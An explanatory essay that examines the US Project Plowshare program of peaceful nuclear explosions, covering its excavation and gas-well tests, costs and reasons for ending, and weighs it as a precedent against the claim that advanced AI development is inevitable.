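# Project Plowshare as a Precedent for Abandoning a Technology

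## What Project Plowshare was and how it is used in arguments about AI

Project Plowshare was a United States government program to find civil uses for nuclear explosions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that produced the country's nuclear weapons, started it in 1957, and the government ended it in the mid-1970s. The commission's scientists wanted to dig harbors and canals, cut roads through mountains and free natural gas from rock. They set off 35 nuclear explosives, but the program produced no working canal, harbor or gas field. Plowshare is now a minor example in the debate over whether people can decide against building advanced artificial intelligence, or whether such a useful technology will arrive regardless.

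A peaceful nuclear explosion is one set off for a civil purpose. The device differs little from a weapon. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, an official history, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found the designs so similar that it could not declassify them. It therefore began the program at the Secret level, although it expected to supply the explosives to industry one day.

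The explosion's effect depends on its depth. In nuclear excavation, a charge near the surface throws out earth and leaves a crater, and a row of charges leaves a ditch. If a charge is deep enough, the ground contains the blast and the energy breaks rock. In gas stimulation, the fractures let trapped natural gas flow to a well. Engineers measure explosions in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

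### Origins

The political setting for Plowshare was President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, in which he promised that the United States would put nuclear technology to constructive use. According to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024), the speech gave the AEC's scientists no plan for doing this, so they had to come up with projects themselves.

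The first big idea was to replace the Suez Canal. After Egypt nationalized and closed the canal in 1956, Harold Brown, a physicist at the AEC's weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began to wonder whether nuclear explosives could dig a new one, as Pell recounts in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (2023). The laboratory's scientists calculated that 520 explosions could cut a channel about 160 miles long through Israel's Negev desert. Nobody took that scheme further, but the laboratory held a classified conference on the general idea in February 1957, and the AEC approved a program in June.

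Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* reports that the conference was hampered by how little the scientists then knew about how underground explosions behave. They got their first data that September from a weapons test named Rainier, the first American nuclear explosion fully contained underground. Livermore used the result to press for a larger program. The AEC publicly announced Plowshare in June 1958. The name comes from the verse in Isaiah about beating swords into plowshares.

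Edward Teller, a physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, was Livermore's director by then and Plowshare's most prominent advocate. In a 1962 book that Pell quotes, he wrote, "We will change the earth's surface to suit us." His plan for the first two years included a channel through a Pacific reef, two harbors and a canal in Alaska, oil extraction from tar sands and shale, artificial aquifers, and mining by leaching.

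The case for Plowshare rested on cheap energy. In 1964 the AEC published the prices it expected to charge industry: $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2,000-kiloton one. A customer would get 200 times the energy for less than twice the money. At those prices, nuclear explosives looked best for the largest jobs, where conventional digging costs the most. The AEC was not a neutral judge of the offer, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear technology and kept responsibility for radiation safety.

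### Tests, dates and cost

In October 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear testing, which limited the program to paper studies and chemical explosives for almost three years. The first Plowshare explosion, Gnome, went off in a salt bed in New Mexico in December 1961. The last, Rio Blanco, took place in Colorado in May 1973.

The U.S. Department of Energy counts 27 tests and 35 detonations, because explosives that go off together at one site count as a single test, and three of the tests used three or five devices at once. The department also lists a purpose for each test. Most of them, 15 of the 27, served to develop the explosives themselves. Six were excavation experiments and three were gas stimulation experiments, so much less of the testing went into showing that the explosives could do a job.

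Sources give different dates for the end of the program. The Department of Energy dates the termination to June 30, 1975, the close of the fiscal year. Pell and the *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, a technical review of the program, put it in 1977. By either date, Plowshare had gone at least two years without an explosion.

Project Plowshare cost a total of $700 million in 1996 dollars from 1958 to 1977, according to *Top Ten Least Accountable Nuclear Weapons Programs*, a Brookings publication from a research project on nuclear weapons spending. Plowshare was only a runner-up on that list. The attempt to build nuclear-powered military aircraft, which made the top ten, cost $7 billion.

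Proposals ran far ahead of tests. The official history lists 25 projects that the AEC or its partners planned and never carried out. Among them were:

- a cut through the Bristol Mountains in California for a railroad and an interstate highway;
- a cavity for storing natural gas under high pressure in Pennsylvania;
- fractured copper ore in Arizona, from which miners would leach the metal;
- a harbor on the northwest coast of Australia;
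- a geothermal power plant.

A later survey found more than 150 sites or proposed projects, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2022). That count also includes Vela Uniform, a program for detecting nuclear tests by their seismic waves. Many of the projects never got past planning, and only two of the proposed uses, excavation and gas stimulation, reached full field tests.

### The inevitability claim

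In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told *The New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible." *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, a 2025 Guardian article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, opens with this remark. It then gives the reasoning that usually goes with it, which is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is too useful not to build, and that if one developer holds back, a less responsible one will go ahead.

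The inevitability claim thus depends on the value of the technology and the rivalry among those who could build it. It is also a claim about timing. Lovely concedes that nobody can rule out AGI over many thousands of years. The practical question is whether human decisions can change the date, and Lovely thinks it makes a real difference whether AGI comes in five years or in 100.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had already answered the claim at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She begins by noting that the world leaves most possible technologies unbuilt. Many of them are worthless, and she acknowledges that those cases show little about whether people can resist a tempting technology. But she also lists technologies of great apparent value that people have slowed or avoided for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering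 and vaccine trials. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most people think.

Worthless technologies also matter to Grace's argument. She reasons that an AI that would probably destroy its makers has no value to them, so no deep economic force pushes people to build it if they see the danger. If nuclear excavation was valuable and people gave it up because of fallout (the radioactive material that an explosion releases and that later settles on the ground), then Plowshare is a case of restraint against a real incentive. If they dropped it because it wasn't worth doing, it shows only that people can recognize when a technology isn't worth pursuing. That would be some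 comfort to a person who thinks the same of uncontrolled AI, but it wouldn't count against the inevitability claim, which is about valuable technologies.

### What one case can prove

Nate Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, calls such cases "existence proofs" for restraint. In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one object of some kind exists, but not necessarily how many there are or how to find another. Taken strictly, the inevitability claim is that every technology that is useful enough gets built, so a single one that was useful enough but not built refutes it.

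Plowshare need not resemble AI to serve as an existence proof. This makes existence proofs easy to find but limits their value. We can't tell from one case how often restraint succeeds, or whether the conditions that allowed it then exist now. Someone who holds the milder view that useful technologies nearly always get built can accept Plowshare as an exception without changing their mind.

To estimate how often restraint succeeds, one would also have to count the technologies that people did build, which lists of restraint leave out. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, is an exception. It reports that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them, which gives a rate for at least one kind of technology. Maas also thinks the historical record makes people too pessimistic, because weapons that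 were never built are less well remembered than those that were. This seems right, and it is a reason to look for more cases, but it does not tell us how many we would find.

It is harder to establish that an abandoned technology was useful. Someone who thinks technologies are inevitable can always reply that people abandoned it because it wasn't useful enough. Maas considers this a frequent misreading, but grants that in some cases the people in charge really did think a technology unworkable or too expensive. These cases can be hard to identify. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to cost and concerns about risk, while the Brookings list gives poor management, technical problems and the lack of a clear mission as the reasons. Without evidence of a technology's worth that doesn't depend on whether it was abandoned, both sides can claim nearly any case as support.

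The argument that AI could be abandoned because other technologies have been depends partly on how similar the cases are. Maas suggests that past restraint was easier where development was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, where a single institution owned the technology, or where the public disliked it. Maas judged these features absent or weaker in AI. Plowshare had all three: years of tests without a product, one agency that controlled every explosive, and a public that worried about radiation. Sharpe adds that the economic and military incentives for AGI may be far greater than those for any technology restrained so far.

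Scholars of AI governance mostly use nuclear history for purposes other than finding precedents for abandoning a technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons. Scholars borrow terms for strategic rivalry, such as "deterrence", and cite failed policies as warnings. They also use the history to widen the range of proposals that people will discuss. In the 1940s, for instance, serious officials proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The plan failed, but a writer today can cite it to propose something equally ambitious for AI without sounding absurd. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

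An appeal to Plowshare fits best under that last use, making it thinkable to give up a technology. It also has the weaknesses Hatz records, since it is a single case and we cannot observe what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Critics of nuclear analogies often object that a nuclear weapon is a narrow device while AI is a general-purpose technology. That objection does not fit Plowshare neatly, because the project tried and failed to turn the nuclear explosive into something like a general-purpose industrial tool.

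### Who cites Plowshare

Plowshare does not appear in the main text of Hatz's review, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* refers to it only indirectly. AI Impacts collects what it calls resisted technological temptations, which are cases where people had an incentive to pursue a technology but concern about harms that would not soon fall on the decision-maker prevailed. The three cases it has investigated are geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. A separate list of plausible cases, which the group had not investigated as of its last edit in October 2023, includes the one-line entry "Use of nuclear explosions in construction". The entry does not name Plowshare, and "construction" describes the harbors and canals better than the gas wells.

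Other writers who compile such lists leave Plowshare out. One is the novelist Ewan Morrison, who argues that people have often given up a technology after developing it (Morrison, 2025). The table gives the closest entry to Plowshare on each list.

| List | Closest entry to Plowshare |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Nuclear explosions in construction, not investigated |
| Grace | Nuclear energy; fracking; nuclear weapons |
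| Maas | Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb; nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Lovely | Nuclear power; abandoned nuclear weapons programs |
| Sharpe | The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests |
| Morrison | Nothing nuclear; Concorde and the Apollo rockets |

Judging by these lists, Plowshare is a minor example. One list alludes to it in a single line, and none analyzes it. Some of the omissions are a little surprising. Maas includes a Teller bomb that was never built but omits Plowshare, a Teller project that carried out 35 detonations. Sharpe discounts the 1963 test ban as a precedent because nobody had an economic reason to test in the atmosphere. Plowshare would have helped Sharpe's argument, because its excavators did have such a reason, since blasts that throw out earth also release radioactive debris into the air.

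The lists also mix technologies that worked poorly with effective ones that people chose to give up. Morrison includes both London's electric taxis of 1897, which were slow, expensive and prone to break down, and asbestos, which governments banned because it causes cancer.

### What the argument needs

To use Plowshare against the inevitability claim, one has to establish three things about it.

1. The technology was worth having.
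2. People gave it up because of harm and opposition.
3. It stayed given up although a rival carried on.

Teller and the AEC clearly believed the first, and the price list shows why a reasonable person might have agreed with them in 1964. But the *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* concludes that the tests showed gas stimulation worked technically, with its economics still in doubt, and did not show that large-scale excavation was technically or economically feasible.

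The second claim distinguishes restraint from an ordinary business failure, and the official explanations include evidence of both. In a fact sheet, the Nevada National Security Site (2023), which includes the old test ground, attributes the program's end to insufficient support from the public or Congress. It also says the country's energy needs did not justify such an elaborate way of getting gas. One reviewer of Kaufman's *Project Plowshare*, a scholarly history, holds that the nuclear test ban hindered the program most, and also mentions cost overruns and a collapse of public confidence in the AEC. Fear of fallout contributed to some of these causes but had little to do with others.

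The third claim concerns rivalry. The Soviet Union continued its own program of peaceful nuclear explosions after the United States stopped. On the inevitability view, this should have led the United States to resume its program, but it did not. How much this proves depends on what the Soviet Union gained by continuing, because a rival's lead is a reason to compete only if the lead is valuable.

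## Nuclear excavation: the Alaskan harbor, the Sedan crater and the Panama canal plan

Nuclear excavation should provide the clearest evidence if fallout and public opposition ended Plowshare. Engineers could try to keep a gas-well explosion underground, but an explosion that digs a crater has to break the surface, so excavation necessarily released radioactive material into the air. Its history begins with a proposed Alaskan harbor that was never built and ends with a government canal study that concluded in 1970 with advice not to count on nuclear methods.

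### How a buried explosion makes a crater

Nordyke, Circeo and colleagues (1964), in *Nuclear Excavation 1963*, describe four overlapping processes. The explosion melts and vaporizes the surrounding rock and sends out a shock wave that crushes and cracks the ground. When the wave reaches the surface, it reflects downward as a pull instead of a push. The pull breaks the ground, and pieces fly upward. Gas trapped in the cavity expands and lifts the loosened material further. Some of the rubble then falls back and partly fills the hole.

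The size of the crater depends heavily on how deep the charge is buried. If the charge is too shallow, the gas escapes before it can lift much, and if it is too deep, the gas cannot move the ground above. As depth increases, the crater grows to a maximum size and then shrinks to nothing.

Burying the explosive deeper also reduces fallout, because the rubble traps more of the radioactive material. In Nevada's desert soil, about 25 percent of the radioactivity escaped at the depth that made the deepest crater, and about 2 percent escaped at the greater depth that made the widest one. Engineers could not eliminate the release, because some gas and dust escapes when the ground opens to form a crater.

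Crater width and depth grow roughly as the explosive energy raised to the power 1/3.4. Ten times the energy therefore doubles the width and depth and moves seven or eight times as much earth. On the AEC's 1964 price list, the price of an explosive rose much more slowly than its energy, so planners kept returning to enormous projects. To dig a canal, they planned to set off a row of charges together, spaced about one crater radius apart so that the craters would merge into a channel.

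### Project Chariot

The first excavation project was to be a harbor at Cape Thompson, on Alaska's northwest coast. Planning began in 1958. According to Distillations, the version Teller published in 1960 called for setting off four 100-kiloton devices and two 1-megaton devices in a chain (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons). Pell counts five devices but gives the same total of 2.4 megatons. The harbor would have been about 2,700 feet long and 750 feet wide. Planners later switched to smaller explosives, which cut the price by several million dollars.

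The harbor had no obvious users. The sea there froze for nine months of the year. Teller talked of shipping coal, but the coal lay far from the cape and people could reach it only by dog team. As planning went on, Teller struggled to offer any reason for the harbor except to prove that it could be built.

The AEC described the site as a wasteland far from any settlement, although the Iñupiat village of Point Hope was about 30 miles away. Its residents hunted caribou at the site. They knew about the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, which had spread fallout over inhabited islands in the Pacific. They formed a village council and wrote letters questioning the AEC's right to use the land. At a meeting in March 1960, Kitty Kinneeveauk told the agency's representatives that she was sure "you don't like to see your homeland blasted by some other people."

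Biologists at the University of Alaska objected that the AEC had planned no ecological assessment. The agency then paid for one, which grew to 42 studies and 1,200 pages. The researchers found that lichen very efficiently captured fallout from weapons tests around the world. Caribou ate the lichen and people ate the caribou, so local people already carried high levels of radioactivity before anyone had set off an explosion in Alaska. Some of the university's biologists joined residents and conservationists in opposing the project, and in 1960 they helped found the Alaska Conservation Society.

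By 1962 Chariot was on indefinite hold. The AEC never formally canceled it, Pell notes, but the Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site* gives "strong public opposition" as the reason work stopped. Willard Libby, a former AEC commissioner, instead blamed the agency's caution. In 1966 he complained that people had asked why, if the test was so safe, the AEC had spent $3 million counting birds and animals. *Deep Cut*, a history of the sea-level canal plan, points out that Libby had the order wrong, because the AEC had expanded the studies in response to public opposition.

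Chariot is the best evidence in the excavation program that local people and dissenting scientists could stop a project, but it is much weaker evidence that the project they stopped was valuable.

### The Sedan test

The AEC dug its big crater in Nevada instead, detonating a 104-kiloton explosive under the desert in the Sedan test on July 6, 1962. The explosion moved 6.5 million cubic yards of earth and left a crater 330 feet deep and 1,280 feet across. The depth closely matched predictions from smaller chemical explosions, according to Nordyke and colleagues, though the radius was about 15 percent smaller than predicted.

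About 10 percent of the radioactivity escaped. Distillations reports that wind carried detectable amounts as far as South Dakota and Illinois, and that radioactive iodine turned up in milk in Utah. AEC officials told residents that the iodine was short-lived and not very dangerous. State officials vowed to take contaminated food off the market and bill the AEC for it.

Nordyke and colleagues remained confident that cleaner explosives would allow excavation in remote areas with "complete radiological safety". They wrote that more than 90 percent of the escaping fallout came down within five miles. The fallout that traveled farther was indeed a small share of the total, but instruments could detect it, and from 1963 it was a legal problem as well as a health question.

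### The test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 allowed underground explosions only if they did not cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits of the State" that conducted them. This condition made little difference to fully contained explosions, but it was a serious obstacle to excavation because the treaty set no minimum amount of debris and every explosion that made a useful crater released some.

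The AEC argued that only radioactivity above internationally accepted health standards should count as a violation of the treaty. John Kelly, who ran its peaceful explosives division, also argued that the treaty's Russian text was more permissive. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the tests threatened their efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Palanquin excavation test then showed how hard it was to promise compliance. It produced an unexpected crater and more radiation than predicted, and its debris nearly drifted into Canada.

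The treaty harmed the excavation program mostly by delaying tests. The AEC had planned six cratering tests to find out whether it could dig a canal. In 1966 President Johnson postponed the first, Cabriolet, because he feared it would violate the treaty and upset talks with the Soviet Union, according to *Deep Cut*.

### The sea-level canal

In 1964 Congress set up a commission to study a canal without locks between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Panama Canal was too small for the largest ships, and deadly riots that January had shown how unpopular American control of it was in Panama. *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964) estimated that digging with nuclear explosives could cut the total cost by about 65 percent. The five commissioners were enthusiastic about nuclear digging at first, and spent most of their $17.5 million on the two remote routes best suited to it.

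By January 1970 the estimates were less favorable. The figures below come from *Status of the Interoceanic Canal Study*, a progress report by Groves, the Army general in charge of the engineering work.

| Route | Digging method | People in the exclusion area | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, Nicaragua and Costa Rica | Mostly nuclear | More than 250,000 | $3.5 billion |
| 17, Panama | Part nuclear | About 40,000 | $2.9 billion |
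| 23, Panama and Colombia | Part nuclear | No estimate | $3.0 billion |
| 25, Colombia | Part nuclear | Up to 20,000 | $1.9 billion |
| 10, Panama | Conventional | No exclusion area | $2.7 billion |
| 14, Panama | Conventional | No exclusion area | $2.8 billion |

The explosions would have been far larger than any in the test program. Route 17 called for 250 explosives in 27 detonations, the largest of them 11 megatons. Route 25 needed 150 explosives with a total yield of 120 megatons, more than a thousand times that of Sedan. On the Nicaraguan route, people would have had to leave their homes for the whole period of blasting and about a year afterward. Another 30,000 would have left high-rise buildings in Managua and San José on the days of the explosions, in case the shaking brought the buildings down.

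The Livermore scientists thought they could manage all this. *Summary of Nuclear-Excavation Applications*, Toman's 1970 review from the laboratory, reports that spacing the charges more closely had cut the largest planned detonation from 35 megatons to 13. Toman also calculated that people outside the evacuated area would receive a lifetime external dose of less than 4 percent of their dose from natural sources.

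Route 17 had been the favorite, but drilling in the Chucunaque Valley found a thick formation of clay shale, a weak material that slides. Groves feared that the banks might need a slope as gentle as one foot of rise in 14 to be stable. An Army engineer recalls in *Engineer Memoirs* that the country's leading soil experts judged that a nuclear crater there would not hold its shape. The planners had to switch to conventional digging through the valley, at $1.8 billion, and the route lost its price advantage.

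This left Route 25, which was still $800 million cheaper than the best conventional canal. Groves would not recommend it because nobody had tested a cratering explosion in the megaton range, used nuclear explosives to dig through very wet rock, or shown how to join one row of nuclear craters smoothly to the next. Without those tests, Groves said, there was no valid basis for comparing the costs.

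The commissioners had by then lost patience with the AEC. *Deep Cut* recounts that Raymond Hill, a water engineer on the commission, complained of "wishful thinking and not cold blooded technical analysis" after visiting Livermore. The commission debated whether to back another test, the 170-kiloton Sturtevant. Commissioner Kenneth Fields supported it partly as a bargaining move, arguing that without a nuclear route through Colombia the United States would be at Panama's mercy in treaty talks. Most of the other commissioners were less eager, and in early 1970 the Nixon administration let the right season for the test pass.

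The final report, delivered on December 1, 1970, recommended a conventional canal on Route 10 for $2.88 billion. Its cover letter advised the government not to base canal policy on nuclear excavation becoming available. Hill said of the commission's work, "We proved the opposite of what we expected." Neither the conventional canal nor a nuclear-excavated one was built.

### Why nuclear excavation ended

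The commission's official reason was that the technique was unproven, and it was unproven largely because the tests had not taken place. Groves traced every unresolved technical problem on the list to the lag in testing. Fear of fallout crossing a border caused part of that lag, and so did a lack of money. The AEC lost $103 million from its 1967 budget as spending on the Vietnam War rose.

More testing would not have solved the problem of the clay shale, which would have made the favored canal route unworkable regardless of fallout or politics.

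Local refusal ended the harbor plan in Alaska and might have ended the canal plan in Central America. Indigenous Guna and Chocó delegates traveled to Panama City in 1966 to protest that surveyors were landing equipment without their consent. The Guna later agreed to the survey in return for medical help and payment for felled trees. The governments were a bigger obstacle, because even a perfected technique would have needed their permission. When Panamanian and Colombian officials proposed combining Routes 17 and 25 in 1969, they ruled out nuclear methods.

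It was also unclear who wanted nuclear excavation. Groves was convinced that it had a great future, but could think of few projects that needed explosives above 50 kilotons. Between 20 and 50 kilotons, nuclear digging cost about as much as conventional digging. Two smaller projects failed without a major dispute over fallout. One, a cut through California's Bristol Mountains, was supposed to save $8 million, but Toman notes that this estimate left out the price of the explosives. Even at $350,000 each, the AEC's 1964 price for a 10-kiloton explosive, the 23 required would have used up the entire saving. The project lapsed because the tests it required could not be finished before the highway's deadline. The other, a harbor in Australia, fell through when the shipping company's potential customers would not agree on a price for iron ore.

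Fallout probably did the most to stop nuclear excavation. It led to the treaty limits, much of the evacuation and the trouble at Point Hope, and it delayed the experiments. The thin market mattered almost as much and might have been enough by itself. The claim that harm and opposition ended the technology is therefore true of excavation only in the weaker sense that they prevented the testing needed to learn whether it was worth having.

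Other technologies have stalled in a similar way. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes opponents of geoengineering who object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, though this is partly because opponents have blocked the experiments. Geoengineering's usefulness remains unproven, but the case shows that people can stop a technology before its value becomes clear, while its backers still have high hopes for it.

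### Which AI harms are like fallout

Fallout was unusually easy to blame on the people who caused it, because a Plowshare explosion had a known place and time and anyone with the right instruments could look for its fallout. People in Utah could detect radioactive iodine in their milk without relying on the AEC.

Some harms from AI also happen in a specific place where people can observe them. When a driverless car crashes, witnesses can see it and police can investigate. A data center's neighbors can have its water use and generator exhaust measured.

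Harms from the models themselves are often harder to trace. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or helps someone write a fraudulent email, the evidence may be in a private conversation or a company's records, which outsiders cannot sample as they would milk. Outsiders also have trouble seeing what a company is building. AI Impacts observes that a nuclear plant under construction soon becomes recognizable, while a data center training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

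Advocates of slowing AI worry most about losing control of a very capable system, and this harm may be the least like fallout. Two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one, so people can find out how bad the problem is while it is still small. But AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might pose a global risk. Opponents of nuclear excavation could point to the Sedan test, whereas losing control of an AI system might cause a disaster without a smaller event to warn people first.

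### What votes against data centers can stop

The closest parallel in AI to Point Hope's refusal came on November 3, 2026, when Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centers. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 measures that CNBC counted across 10 states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

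A local vote against a data center can keep it out of a town, or make it slower and more expensive to build, but has much less effect on the AI. The company can build in another county or country, and people in the town can still use whatever it trains there. The AEC did much the same when it shelved the Alaskan harbor and dug the Sedan crater in Nevada. The canal was easier to block, since only a few routes were possible and foreign governments controlled them. Data centers are more like the crater, because many places can supply the land, electricity and, often, water they need.

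The voters' reasons also limit what the votes can achieve. The people of Point Hope objected to the explosions themselves, but a town that objects to higher electricity bills might welcome a data center that pays for its own power, even though the AI trained there would be no safer.

Local opposition can still add up, as it did with nuclear power. AI Impacts attributes strict American safety rules largely to public outcry, and estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. From about 1970, utilities built fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and nuclear power stayed uncompetitive in many places. The effect varied greatly by country. Italy banned nuclear power, while France accepted it.

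Enough votes against data centers could likewise make computing scarcer and more expensive. But the effect on AI might be smaller, because researchers can keep improving their methods with the machines they already have. AI Impacts says it is very uncertain how much limits on the use of AI would slow the development of dangerous systems.

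## Nuclear gas wells and the end of the US program

Gas stimulation is the Plowshare technology most likely to have been worth having, which excavation was not. It needed no crater, so the test ban was much less of an obstacle, and it had willing customers. The Nevada National Security Site calls it the most promising use the program found.

In the early 1970s, federal forecasters expected the country's shortage of natural gas to grow until at least 1990. Wyoming, Colorado and Utah had huge deposits in "tight" rock, whose pores connect so poorly that gas barely flows through it. In April 1974, GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed ways to extract this gas. A task force of officials, academics and gas companies had estimated that nuclear explosives could recover up to 300 trillion cubic feet, more than 12 times the country's output in 1972. The task force thought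 hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, might recover as much.

### How a nuclear gas well works

Engineers lowered a nuclear explosive down a deep hole and set it off. The explosion vaporized the rock around it and opened a cavity full of hot gas, which expanded until its pressure matched the weight of the rock above. As the cavity cooled, molten rock ran to the bottom, and the roof caved in until it could support itself. This left a tall column of rubble, called a chimney, surrounded by cracked rock.

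The engineers then drilled into the chimney and let the gas out. An ordinary well is several inches wide, but the chimney acted like a well several hundred feet wide. The cracks were supposed to carry gas to the chimney from farther away.

Most of the radioactive material with a high melting point stayed in the molten rock, which hardened into glass, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Rulison, Colorado, Site*. But krypton-85, a chemically inert radioactive gas that forms when atoms split, mixes with the natural gas. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, can replace the ordinary hydrogen in water vapor and in the natural gas itself. Pell notes that the operators could not filter out either one. They could dilute the natural gas with gas from ordinary wells, or burn off the first output while cleaner gas flowed in from the surrounding rock.

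### Gasbuggy, Rulison and Rio Blanco

The AEC carried out three gas tests, each with private partners and the Department of the Interior. The table is based mainly on GAO's review, the government fact sheet on Rulison, and two U.S. Department of Energy fact sheets, *Gasbuggy, New Mexico, Site* (2021) and *Rio Blanco, Colorado, Site*.

| | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 10, 1967 | September 10, 1969 | May 17, 1973 |
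| Place | San Juan Basin, New Mexico | Piceance Basin, Colorado | Piceance Basin, Colorado |
| Depth | 4,227 feet | 8,425 feet | 5,840, 6,230 and 6,690 feet |
| Yield | 29 kilotons | About 40 kilotons | Three explosives of 30 to 33 kilotons |
| Main private partners | El Paso Natural Gas | Austral Oil, CER Geonuclear | CER Geonuclear, Continental Oil |
| Cost | $5.7 million | About $8 million | About $8.4 million |
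| Private share of cost | 40 percent | 80 percent | 85 percent |
| Lifetime gas forecast before the test | 3.7 billion cubic feet | 1.7 to 7.1 billion | 20 to 25 billion |
| Forecast after the test | 0.9 billion | 2 to 6 billion | None in GAO's review |
| Gas produced in testing | 213 million cubic feet | 455 million | About 125 million |
| Radioactivity | Tritium in the gas; some seepage up a firing cable | Tritium in the gas | Cesium-137 and strontium-90 |

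Gasbuggy and Rulison increased the flow of gas. AEC records showed that each would recover at least five times as much as nearby conventional wells. But Gasbuggy's expected output fell to a quarter of the original forecast, and its gas gave off much less heat than normal when burned. A Bureau of Mines official told GAO that the geology had differed from what the forecasters assumed and that the cracks might be closing. AEC officials thought the cracks were still open. Livermore scientists said it could take years to find out.

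Rio Blanco had worse results. Its planners stacked three explosives in one hole so that their chimneys would join into a single tall one, but the chimneys didn't join, and the cracks did not reach as far as predicted.

Nobody ever sold gas from these wells. Pell writes that the AEC would not permit Austral to sell Rulison's gas, but GAO found in 1974 that nobody had applied to distribute it. One gas company was waiting to apply until commercial development looked imminent.

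The reported radiation doses were tiny, though that did not guarantee that people would buy the gas. An older fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Energy puts the dose from burning off Rulison's gas at 1/50,000 of the annual limit for the public. A Livermore study calculated that using diluted nuclear gas at home would add less than 1 percent to the radiation people already received from natural sources.

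### What the gas was worth

Rulison produced its 455 million cubic feet between October 1970 and April 1971. Producers were then getting an average of about $0.18 per thousand cubic feet, according to *U.S. Natural Gas Wellhead Price*, a federal data series. If every bit of the gas had been clean enough to sell, it would have brought in:

455,000 thousand cubic feet × $0.18 = $81,900

The test cost about $8 million, so the gas was worth about 1 percent of the cost.

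That comparison is unfair because the well could have kept producing for years. But even if it had produced 6 billion cubic feet, the top of the revised forecast, the gas would have been worth $1.08 million at the same price, less than 14 percent of the cost. Austral and the AEC would have needed about $1.33 per thousand cubic feet to break even at that volume, more than seven times the going rate, before interest.

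A commercial well would also have cost less than a heavily instrumented experiment. But on the AEC's 1964 price list, even a 10-kiloton explosive cost $350,000, and Rulison used one about four times as powerful. At the low end of the revised forecast, all the gas the well would ever produce was worth $360,000.

AEC officials told GAO that they had never expected a single explosive to pay for itself, but hoped that several 100-kiloton explosives, set off minutes apart in one hole, would. The task force used this design to project costs for 1980, and GAO then varied the assumptions. In the best case, nuclear gas from Wyoming's Green River Basin would cost $0.51 per thousand cubic feet and gas from hydraulic fracturing $0.63. In the worst case, nuclear gas would cost $1.10 and gas from fracturing $0.89. These figures assume a 15 percent return on investment.

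Either method might have found buyers at those prices, since GAO expected the alternatives, such as gas made from coal, to be expensive too. The average price of American gas reached $1.59 in 1980. Inflation would also have raised the cost of nuclear wells, but the estimates show that the idea was not absurd. However, they were for a method nobody had tried. The AEC had planned to test it in Wyoming with five explosives, in a project called Wagon Wheel, but by 1974 it had not decided whether to ask for the money.

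### Thousands of explosions

Stimulating one well would have made no difference to the country's gas supply. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges* (1973), the plan was to follow Rio Blanco with 12 to 30 more explosions, and then with 60 to 300 to create 20 to 60 producing wells, enough to justify a large pipeline. The AEC estimated that full development would take 400 to 1,400 explosions over about 35 years.

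The task force arrived at a much larger number. It estimated that companies would have to drill 5,680 wells and set off 29,680 explosives of 100 kilotons each to recover 40 to 50 percent of the gas in the three Rocky Mountain basins. AEC officials called this estimate reasonable. Over the planned 35 to 65 years, that would average more than one explosion a day.

Problems that were tolerable in a single test would have become routine in commercial production. For Rio Blanco, the AEC asked everyone within about 7.5 miles to leave and emptied eight mines, and its industrial partner spent about $142,500 on bracing structures. After Rulison, the AEC settled 326 damage claims for a total of $155,676. Each commercial well would also have produced 1,000 to 3,000 barrels of radioactive water a day for about a year, and the AEC had not decided how to dispose of it.

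The explosions might even have destroyed a more valuable fuel, shale oil. Much of the gas lay near oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, and the Department of the Interior feared that the blasts would collapse the shale mines. One of its officials thought that the richest shale could yield 300 billion barrels of oil, with about six times the heating value of all the gas the task force hoped to extract. The AEC replied that good planning could make the blasting and the mining compatible.

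### How the program ended

Lawsuits delayed the gas tests but did not stop them. Conservation groups held up Rulison for a time. Before Rio Blanco, environmental groups challenged a state permit for disposing of radioactive waste, and a Colorado judge ruled against them three days before the explosion. But the judge agreed with them that the state had the authority to regulate such projects, which might have mattered later.

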